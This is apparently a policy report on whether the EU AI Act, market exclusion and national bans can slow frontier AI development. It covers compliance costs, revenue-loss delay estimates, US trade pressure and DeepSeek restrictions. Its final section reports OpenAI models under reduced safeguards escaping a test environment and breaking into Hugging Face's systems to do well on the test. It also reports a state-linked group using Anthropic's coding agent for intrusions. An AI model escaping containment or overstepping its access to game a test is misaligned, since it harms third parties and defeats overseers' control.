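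*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that even the documents developers prepare for different regulators might converge, since a compliance team would rather prepare one package than five. The article calls for the AI Office to publish a common template for evaluation summaries, stating which version of a model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then use a summary written for Brussels without repeating the tests.

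This saves developers money only if other regulators ask for such documents and accept the EU's format. Christoph concedes that countries trying to build their own AI industries may prefer their own frameworks, even if they cost more. According to Schwab and colleagues, he also warns that companies without guidance design a separate compliance package for each jurisdiction, and that these packages are expensive to unify later.

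### What developers did in Europe

The best evidence on developers' behaviour comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, GovAI's researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

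The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% and 15%. The researchers found 68 cases in all. They apparently counted a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 releases add up to about 68. They attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

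Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its application to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more difficulty than text models. For example, Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK after launching elsewhere in December 2024.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the strongest model of the day, and none did in the UK, judged by Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, but software developers there could use it through the programming interface from the day of the American launch. Anthropic held back one way of using the model, which is the kind of divisibility that Christoph describes, and evidently did not need a different model for Europe.

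Delays were more common in the EU than in the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. Market size does not explain the difference, since the EU is the larger market. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. If so, developers respond at least as much to how they expect regulators to behave as to the wording of the law.

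Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld in either place, though developers released several models only to approved organisations. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial and had better compliance departments, and that regulators had clarified the law. This fits the idea that companies delay when waiting makes compliance cheaper.

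GovAI's count of delays is more reliable than its explanation for them, which the researchers call tentative. They say regulation was the primary cause of the 56 cases, though not necessarily the only one. The study was not formally peer reviewed, and public sources may overstate the role of regulation, because a company that dislikes a law has a motive to blame it for a late launch.

The study also provides little evidence about the AI Act's effects. The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or prevented releases, but its duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes one of the researchers, John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. That is reasonable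 advice for a government worried about access, but release dates do not settle whether the rules influence training, because they do not show whether a developer changed its model during a delay. The 89% of releases that reached the EU on time are also inconclusive, since their developers may have complied everywhere or changed only their paperwork.

### The 2022 forecast and what followed

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the AI Act would have both a de facto and a de jure effect. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest among large American companies that sell "high-risk" systems, a category in the Act that includes medical devices and some software for managing workers. They cite an estimate that these systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought companies might follow the requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity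 in other countries too. It is too early to judge this part of the forecast. In February 2026, according to Christoph, European standards bodies were still drafting the technical standards for high-risk systems and hoped to publish them by the end of the year.

Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add duties for general-purpose models, which the draft EU AI Act did not then class as high-risk. Legislators later added such duties. The two also expected developers to want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. But a company that signed the code of practice does not necessarily apply it worldwide.

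They also pointed out that a few dominant firms can more easily adopt a standard together, since none is then at a disadvantage to the others. Google and Facebook, for instance, applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. Frontier AI also has few developers, but Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice and competition from China make coordination harder.

The prediction that other governments would copy the Act has proved less accurate. Apart from two laws in Peru, CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The later mapping by Schwab and colleagues shows somewhat more activity, including bills in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile. South Korea has a binding law that, like the EU's, bases a duty on a property of the model itself, but with a different threshold. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a more sceptical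 early forecast, expected only a limited Brussels Effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasts the Brussels Effect with a theory in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from one another.

When other countries copy an EU requirement, they affect developers' choices as well as the EU's prestige. Each country that adopts the same requirement leaves fewer customers to justify making a non-compliant version. In the worked example, this reduces W, which makes a separate version for A less attractive. Laws with similar aims but different thresholds and forms reduce W much less.

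### Safety practices or capability

The AI Act's effect is easiest to see in disclosure. The Act requires public summaries of training content, which people outside Europe can read too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that many more providers had published summaries by the start of enforcement in August. The Lab had found 39 summaries but thought another 20 models lacked one. Companies that had long kept quiet about their data therefore responded to the rule, though incompletely.

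An effect on safety testing and security is harder to establish. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would move frontier companies towards safer practices. But leading companies already had voluntary safety commitments, which *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared with the third draft of the code. If a company already did what a measure requires, its compliance after signing is not evidence of European influence. The code may still make it harder for a company to drop a practice when competition intensifies, but this effect would be visible only if a company wanted to drop one.

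Models released before August 2025 provide even less evidence. Their providers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Better evidence would be a company adding a new kind of test or tightening its security because the code required it, then doing the same for models it did not sell in Europe.

Testing, securing and documenting a model do not in themselves make it less capable. They may slow its release, and they use staff and computing power that the developer could have spent on training, but probably only a small amount compared with what training a leading model takes. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also require accuracy and robustness, which a developer achieves by making a better system.

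A market rule could still lower a model's capability. To satisfy European law, a developer might leave personal data or reserved works out of the training data, producing a model with less knowledge. It might also remove a dangerous ability, because the code requires signatories to keep systemic risks acceptable. Tesla's update shows that a market rule can make a product do less, but the limits applied only on European roads.

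GovAI found no case of a developer training a weaker model for the whole world because of one market's law, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened, since the researchers compared release dates rather than capabilities. The potential loss of sales suggests that it would be rare, at least for abilities that customers pay for. A developer would rather restrict such an ability in Europe, or launch there later, than remove it for everyone. But a European requirement could plausibly lead a developer to remove an ability with few legitimate buyers, such as detailed help with making a pathogen, in all markets, because doing so would lose few sales.

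## How much losing a market slows a developer

A developer that will not change its model for country A can leave and, according to the sceptics, carry on without A's customers. Few people would dispute that a leading American developer could survive losing one market, but it might reach each new level of capability later than planned. The delay would depend on how much of its development A's customers were funding and whether other funding would replace theirs.

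### From lost sales to fewer chips

Lost sales leave the firm in B with less cash to spend on development. They also lower the profits investors expect, so investors invest less or ask for a larger share of the company. With less money, the firm buys or rents fewer chips, runs fewer experiments, and trains its next large model later or on a smaller scale.

Any of these steps can fail. Anthropic's latest large funding round shows why investors might not withdraw. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The new investors therefore received about 6.7% of the company. If lost markets had reduced the company's pre-round value by a third, the new investors would have received about 9.8% for the same sum. The existing owners would probably have preferred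 giving up that larger share to falling behind OpenAI.

Shareholders would also struggle to force Anthropic to cut spending. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Outside investors can still refuse to provide new money.

When chips are scarce, losing revenue may not leave a developer with less computing power for development. Serving customers also takes computing power, and a firm that leaves A can use that capacity for research or for customers elsewhere. Sacra reports that Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. A company in that position could rent less of it after losing a market, and the savings would offset part of the lost revenue.

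### A formula for the delay

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the time lost. Let s be the share of revenue that the developer loses, G the factor by which its development spending grows each year, and e the percentage by which spending falls for each 1% of revenue lost. Then

delay in years = e × ln(1/(1−s)) / ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss multiplies spending by (1−s)^e. Spending then grows by the factor G each year, as before, and the delay is the time it needs to climb back to the level from which it fell.

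Suppose the firm in B was about to spend €10 billion a year on development and planned to triple that every year. It loses 20% of its revenue and cuts spending by the same percentage, so e is 1 and spending falls to €8 billion. At the planned growth rate, spending returns to €10 billion after about 2.4 months, and the firm stays 2.4 months behind its original plan. If spending only doubled each year, the delay would be 3.9 months. If the firm lost half its revenue and spending tripled each year, the delay would be 7.6 months.

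The faster a developer's spending grows, the less a lost market slows it, because it makes up the lost spending sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew even faster, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Sacra. But this total includes the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of requests, so it is a poor measure of development spending.

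The formula assumes that the loss happens once and does not affect later growth. If the loss also made investors more cautious, the delay would keep increasing. For example, if the firm's spending grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3, it would reach the level planned for next year 2.4 months late and the level planned for three years from now more than seven months late.

It also assumes that capability depends only on spending. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, which partly make up for a smaller budget. If better methods tripled what each euro achieved every year, on top of the tripling in spending, the delay would be half as long. In practice the delay would shrink by less than that, because developers pay for some of the research behind these methods.

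Spending also comes in large amounts, so a firm slightly short of the money for a training run might borrow the rest and lose no time, or it might postpone the run for longer than the formula implies. The formula also describes only one developer. If that developer's rivals keep access to A's market, the frontier slows less, for the reasons given earlier about the runner-up's lag.

### Revenue by region

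The 20% in the example was only an illustration. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the company's prospectus. That third covers every foreign country, so the EU's share must be smaller.

The table shows the delay in months if spending falls in proportion to revenue (e = 1). The first row assumes that one bloc accounts for half of Anthropic's foreign revenue, which is a guess.

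| Revenue lost | Spending doubles yearly | Spending triples yearly | Spending grows 3.5 times yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (half of foreign revenue) | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20% (the example) | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 33% (all foreign revenue) | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 |

If every foreign country closed its market to Anthropic at once, the company would fall four to seven months behind its plan. Losing a single country that supplied 2% of its revenue would delay it by about a week if spending tripled each year.

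The regional figure may also be imprecise. According to the same item, about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. If a US cloud company resells a model to a bank in Frankfurt, the regional split may depend on where Anthropic records the sale. Foreign demand could therefore be somewhat more or less than a third.

There is no comparable public figure for OpenAI. PitchBook (2026) reports that the company filed on 8 June 2026 for a share offering, but *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI had delayed the offering until 2027.

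AI revenue by region would be a weaker guide to how much losing a market would slow Google, because the company can pay for AI development from advertising. Its parent, Alphabet, attributed 29% of its 2024 revenue to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A rule that removed only Google's AI models from one of those markets would not affect most of that revenue. A government could do more damage by also threatening the advertising business, but a rule about AI models does not normally give it that power.

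### How much of development customers pay for

The formula is most sensitive to e, which nobody has measured for AI developers. Anthropic's accounts at least show how much one developer depends on its customers.

Until recently, Anthropic depended very little on revenue from customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports a 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion. Customers therefore covered at most 36% of operating costs that year, and investors covered the rest.

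If Anthropic had lost all its foreign customers in 2025, it would have lost about $1.5 billion, equal to 12% of its operating costs. If investors had contributed as much as before and the company had cut every kind of spending by 12%, e in the formula would have been about 0.3. With spending tripling each year, the delay would have been about 1.4 months rather than the 4.4 months in the table.

Sacra reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue covered about 96% of operating costs. The same calculation now gives an e close to 1. The sceptics' premise was therefore safer for Anthropic when the company was making heavy losses than it is now that it nearly breaks even. As developers come to cover their costs from revenue, they have more to lose from a closed market.

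Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion, according to Rijo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company has spent very little of what it raised. Its savings could cover the loss of a third of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.7 billion, every quarter for almost six years if it spent them on nothing else.

Sacra puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. Most of this pays for computing power that the company ordered before it had customers to use it. In the short run, such contracts weaken the link between sales and development, because Anthropic has to pay for the chips even if it loses the regulating country's market. Over several years they could strengthen that link, because if investors began to doubt that Anthropic could meet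 its commitments, many of them might pull back at once, and spending could fall by a larger percentage than revenue.

Growth elsewhere could also replace the lost sales. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, down from 144% the quarter before. At the slower rate, a company that lost a third of its revenue would recover it in a little over three months. It would still earn less than if it had kept the market, but it would not have to cut existing projects for long. No company can grow at that rate for many years, so a market lost in 2030 may take much longer to replace.

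### Research on market size and innovation

Economists have studied the link between sales and innovation most closely in medicine. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) estimates how drug companies respond to demand, using the ageing of the American population. Different age groups take different drugs, so when the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age, the potential market grew for some categories of drug and shrank for others. Drug companies had not caused these changes, which makes it easier to tell whether demand drives innovation or the other way round. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs in that category.

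If e were 4, the delay for a firm that loses 20% of its revenue, and whose spending triples each year, would rise from 2.4 to about 9.7 months. That would be enough to erase an American developer's average lead over China. But it would also mean the firm cut its development spending by 59% after losing a fifth of its revenue, which is hard to imagine at a company with rivals a few months behind it.

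There are two reasons not to apply the drug estimate to AI. Acemoglu and Linn counted new drugs rather than research spending. They also compared categories of drugs, and when the market for one category shrinks, a company can move its researchers to another. New drugs in the shrinking category may then fall sharply even though total research hardly changes. If A closes its market, the firm in B might similarly drop work on A's language or on software for A's tax system, but its general-purpose model would still be worth improving because it serves customers in other countries.

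Rivalry is probably also stronger in AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that no developer had a lasting advantage over the others. A company that believes this will cut its marketing, free services or margins before it delays the next model.

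Even within medicine, later estimates are much lower. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales data from many countries and found that a 1% larger expected market led to about 0.23% more drugs with new active ingredients. With that value for e, the delay in the same example is about 17 days. The two studies use different methods, periods and measures of a market, but their estimates for the same industry differ by a factor of seventeen, so neither is a safe guide to another industry.

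Research on exporters comes closer to the case of A and B. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) examines how French firms responded when export demand changed for reasons outside their control. Only firms that were already among the more productive patented more after foreign demand rose, and the increase came two to five years later. Frontier developers surely belong among the more productive firms, so this is evidence that foreign sales matter to them. The lag is less encouraging for A, because the developer will have released several new generations of models within two years of a ban.

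Together, these studies make it likely that losing a market slows innovation somewhat. For AI, a value of e between 0.3 and 1 seems the most reasonable guess, because it matches the extent to which revenue has paid for development. Losing a fifth of revenue would then delay a developer by between about three weeks and four months, depending on e and on how fast its spending grows.

### American developers without China

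China is close to a natural experiment because it has the world's second-largest economy and American chatbots are largely absent from it. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT and many other American services. Since August 2023 it has also required companies offering generative AI to the public to follow its content rules and, in many cases, to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. American developers have kept away too. OpenAI does not support access from China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been using its programming interface anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

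American developers kept their lead on Epoch AI's index after losing these customers, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company's own decision in September 2025 would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was perhaps a twentieth of its revenue for the year.

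The case shows that a developer can reach the frontier and stay there without access to one of the world's largest markets. It is therefore strong evidence that a large country cannot stop frontier development by keeping the product out of its market.

It is much weaker evidence about delay, because nobody can observe how fast American developers would have advanced with Chinese customers. If China would otherwise have supplied 15% of their revenue, then with an e of 1 and spending tripling each year, they would now be less than two months behind where they could have been. The average gap between American and Chinese models is seven months, so a delay of less than two months could easily have gone unnoticed.

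American developers also never had much revenue from China to lose. They planned their spending without it, and their investors knew that. Suddenly losing the European market would do more harm to a company that had borrowed against expected sales there. The American lead also has other causes, including restrictions on the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so American developers might have kept it even if losing the Chinese market had hurt them a good deal.

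Closing the Chinese market may have sped up AI development overall. Chinese developers did not have to compete with ChatGPT for customers at home, and some of them now publish open-weight models that put pressure on American prices. American companies and officials regularly cite Chinese competition as a reason to build faster. Most dependent states are too small to support developers of their own, but if A is large enough, a ban could have a similar effect and create a new competitor.

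### Leicht's political objection

The calculations so far assume that A closes its market. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, doubts that governments outside the United States and China would do so. His January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addresses people who hope to make American AI safer through laws in Europe and elsewhere.

Leicht accepts that a country's conditions for market entry in effect regulate development abroad if the market is vital and a company cannot easily build a separate product for it. On this point he is closer to Bradford than to Koonin. But he objects that governments will not enforce such conditions once they matter.

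He argues first that enforcement lasts only while compliance is easy for the companies. When a requirement becomes too burdensome, a frontier developer can ask the American government for help and use its economic power to get around the rule. A law could therefore appear to work for years, with companies filing reports and answering questions, and still fail the first time an official tried to keep a valuable model off the market.

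The Commission's enforcement record since August 2026 is too short to test this claim. Leicht's other claim, that enforcement of the AI Act has been delayed numerous times, is less well supported. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, but its powers over general-purpose models began on the date set in the Act. European companies had also asked for more time, so American pressure was not the only reason for the proposal.

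Leicht also argues that the United States watches closely who regulates its technology companies, and that European governments are selective about which disputes they pursue because they fear retaliation. He doubts that a change of president would help much, since a Democratic administration would not be eager for Europeans to regulate American AI either.

He also thinks that regulating foreign companies through one's own market works best the first time. In his account, the GDPR succeeded because mid-level officials negotiated it before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had built their compliance systems by the time opposition grew. Heads of government have paid attention to AI from early on, so opponents mobilise before a law is established. This is plausible, but the GDPR met more early opposition than he suggests. It became law even though American companies lobbied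 heavily against it and the European Parliament received thousands of proposed amendments.

Finally, Leicht believes the attempt does harm. A country that presses Washington on frontier safety uses up influence it may need for its own economy or defence. American opponents of safety rules can also present them as a European import. He would rather see governments invest in defences against misuse and prepare for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American AI companies. He grants that the AI Act brought some transparency, but doubts it adds enough to what California's law already requires to justify the effort.

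These drawbacks are real, but they do not show that market rules have no effect on development. A government could decide that a safer model justifies all of them. The argument about retaliation is more serious because retaliation could lead a government to drop the rule.

### What Washington has threatened

American officials have repeatedly linked trade terms to European digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. In September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers in Brussels that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on changes to the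 EU's digital rules.

The threats became more specific in December 2025, when the US Trade Representative's office said it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the EU's law on online platforms.

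Pressure of this kind has worked at least once. Canada had introduced a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, with the first payments due at the end of June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it.

The EU has been firmer, though cautious. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and X, the social network, €120 million under its digital laws, in addition to the fine on Google. The Commission made some of these decisions despite explicit threats, so Leicht's claim is too strong if it means Europe always gives way. But a fine of that size is a minor expense for Apple or Google. None of these decisions removed a major American product from the European market, and a regulator would have to do that before lost sales could slow development.

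Washington can also threaten larger losses than the EU can. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would cost roughly €5 billion a year, although American buyers would pay part of it. A provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million for breaching its duties under the AI Act. An EU trade commissioner could reasonably question whether a dispute over one company's safety report was worth risking tariffs on all EU goods exports to the United States.

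### The case for enforcing the rules anyway

Supporters of full enforcement, such as the groups behind the open letter on the AI Act, can give several answers to Leicht.

Restraint does not protect a government from retaliation. American officials objected to taxes, competition rules and platform rules, and some of their threats came before the EU had penalized the companies concerned. If Washington objects to the laws themselves, a government that stops enforcing them still faces the dispute and also loses the benefit of the rules. Canada's retreat supports Leicht's prediction that governments give way, but it also showed Washington that such threats work.

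Another answer is that most of the Act's duties are not burdensome enough to provoke a serious fight. A developer that already tests its models has little reason to ask the president for help just because it must send the results to Brussels. This answer is convincing for reporting and testing, but it doesn't rebut Leicht's main point about rules that would change what a developer builds.

The EU can also retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it restrict a country's access to European public contracts, services markets and intellectual property protection if that country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. The EU had not used the instrument by the end of 2025. Member states disagree about how much risk to take, and those that export the most to the United States have the strongest reason to hold back, so Washington may doubt that the EU would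 use it.

Events since January 2026 have strengthened the supporters' argument. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems, and the American government has restricted two of Anthropic's models on security grounds. Leicht wrote before these events. The American government would now find it harder to describe a European demand for better containment as an attack on American business, because its own officials have similar worries, though it might still object to a European regulator making the decision.

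Leicht writes that states with an important place in the chip supply chain have real leverage, though using it would be economically suicidal, and that middle powers could influence development again if they first became stronger. Developers would also find broad regulation harder to ignore than one country's ban. If many governments imposed costly rules at the same time, investors would have to lower their expectations for every developer, and no rival could take the lead by serving the markets that another had left.

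The effect would still depend on how much revenue the developers lost. If Anthropic lost all its foreign revenue, the delay would be four to seven months with an e of 1. But most companies would comply with costly rules rather than give up a third of their sales. If compliance used up a tenth of foreign revenue, Anthropic would lose about 3% of its total revenue, and the same formula gives a delay of 11 days if spending triples each year.

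## What crosses the border despite a ban

If A bans the service of the firm in B, the firm's AI can still affect A. People in A may be able to download the model, somebody abroad can use it to attack them, and foreign companies can use it to compete with companies in A.

### What the DeepSeek restrictions achieved

The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs a free chatbot and publishes the weights of its models. Since January 2025, many governments have restricted DeepSeek. Some of these measures remove an app from stores, some apply only to government devices, and very few affect downloaded weights, though news reports tend to call them all bans.

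Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it handled personal data. According to the authority's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company replied that it had not entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Because the app had already disappeared from stores, the authority's questions may have had more effect than its order.

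Some time later, Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website and any copy of the app they had already installed. Italian law lets authorities make internet providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football, but it gave the privacy authority no such power. The authority could only point out the breach to an association of providers, which did not block the site. Longo added that American technology companies tend to comply with European privacy law because they have offices and large revenues in Europe. DeepSeek had no European office and little to lose by not complying.

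Italy's competition authority had more success with a smaller demand. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, and in December 2025 it accepted the company's promise to add warnings and terms of use in Italian (AGCM (2025)). Officials recorded an exchange with the chatbot six days before the decision, more than ten months after the privacy order. DeepSeek also promised to reduce false answers by filtering its training data more carefully and changing its post-training. The Italian consumer case therefore produced a commitment about development in China, but DeepSeek would probably have done this work anyway, since any developer wants fewer false answers.

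South Korea also halted downloads of the DeepSeek app in early 2025 (GZERO Media, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). Downloads resumed that April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Korean users. The suspension therefore imposed a condition of entry rather than a lasting ban.

Governments have more control over their own devices. Fortune (2025) reported in February that year on bans on government use of DeepSeek in Australia, Taiwan and South Korea. Australia told its departments to remove every DeepSeek product, application and web service they found, which they could do because they manage the computers. Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?* notes that the national broadcaster, the postal service and the company that runs the broadband network followed the order although it did not apply to them. Private citizens could still use the chatbot on their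 own phones.

People can still run downloaded weights on a private computer after an app removal or a device ban, because the weights work without any connection to DeepSeek. A regulator therefore cannot cut them off by giving orders to the company or an app store. Some governments do not want to stop this use. The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's services from its public administration in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but 3DTested's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information* describes an exception for the open models if they cannot contact the company's servers. This exception makes sense for a government that mainly wants to keep its data out of China.

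The United States has gone further. Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The order dates from late July 2026 and became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. An agency can find an app called DeepSeek much more easily than it can discover that a supplier built a document search tool on DeepSeek's weights and gave it another name. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, identifies such products as the main difficulty and adds that the order does not apply to private computers.

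### Chinese models in American companies

American companies have widely adopted Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on this in November, after a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

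The investigators focused on the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

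These figures come from the companies themselves, and the committees chose companies they already knew or suspected were using Chinese models. The figures show that large businesses rely on such models for routine work, but not what share of American companies do. Spending figures would not show that share either, because Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

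For now, a ban on using free weights puts very little financial pressure on the company that trained them, which limits how much the ban could slow development. If Congress forbade Airbnb to use Qwen, Alibaba would lose no payments from Airbnb, so the formula would give a delay of zero. Alibaba might still lose some influence and some future customers. A ban could also cut off more revenue in future, because new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

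The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than radio equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the twelve recommendations in the chairmen's report, including an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would state which models a product contains. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is much narrower than a ban on all commercial use and probably more realistic, since a government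 can check its contractors more easily than every business in the country. The bill of materials would help identify the renamed models, but only where suppliers are honest or someone audits them.

### Harm from abroad

The police in A could in principle seize a computer in A that runs a downloaded model, but they can't do this when someone runs a model abroad to break into a computer in A.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were running with reduced safeguards. They left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them do well on the test,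 according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

Suppose Hugging Face had been a company in A, and A had banned all of OpenAI's services. The ban would not have protected Hugging Face, because an attacker can attack a company without selling it anything. The unreleased model was not on sale anywhere, so A had no sale to forbid. A could still have prosecuted or sued OpenAI under A's ordinary computer intrusion laws, but only after the damage was done, and the evidence and staff would have been in B.

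A country that lets OpenAI sell under conditions is somewhat better placed to learn about the company's incidents. The European Commission could ask OpenAI about them because it sells models in the EU, though the Commission's enforcement powers began only days after this incident became public. If Country A had banned the company outright, it would have given up that source of information.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news stories saying that the models "went rogue". They argue that the models pursued the goal they had been given, and that the failure lay with the people who reduced the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. They also think regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which developers release models and too little to how organisations deploy and contain them. Any organisation can take steps to contain its own systems, so A could require this of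 laboratories and companies on its territory.

The response to the attack is another reason for caution about bans. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own servers to deal with the breach. A strict ban on Chinese weights would have deprived the company of this tool without affecting the attacking models.

Deliberate attacks raise the same problem. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, although Anthropic does not offer its services in China. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. A third country's ban is even less likely to stop determined users than a developer's own refusal to serve their country.

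South Korea had barred DeepSeek from government devices for more than a year and a half when hackers attacked its banks in the autumn of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had mainly used a DeepSeek model, along with models from the Chinese developer Zhipu and from the maker of Grok (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) puts the number of affected firms at 16. The police have not established where the attacker was, and it is unclear whether the attacker downloaded the DeepSeek model or used it as a service. Either way, the ban applied only to government devices, so it did not affect the attacker's access to the model.

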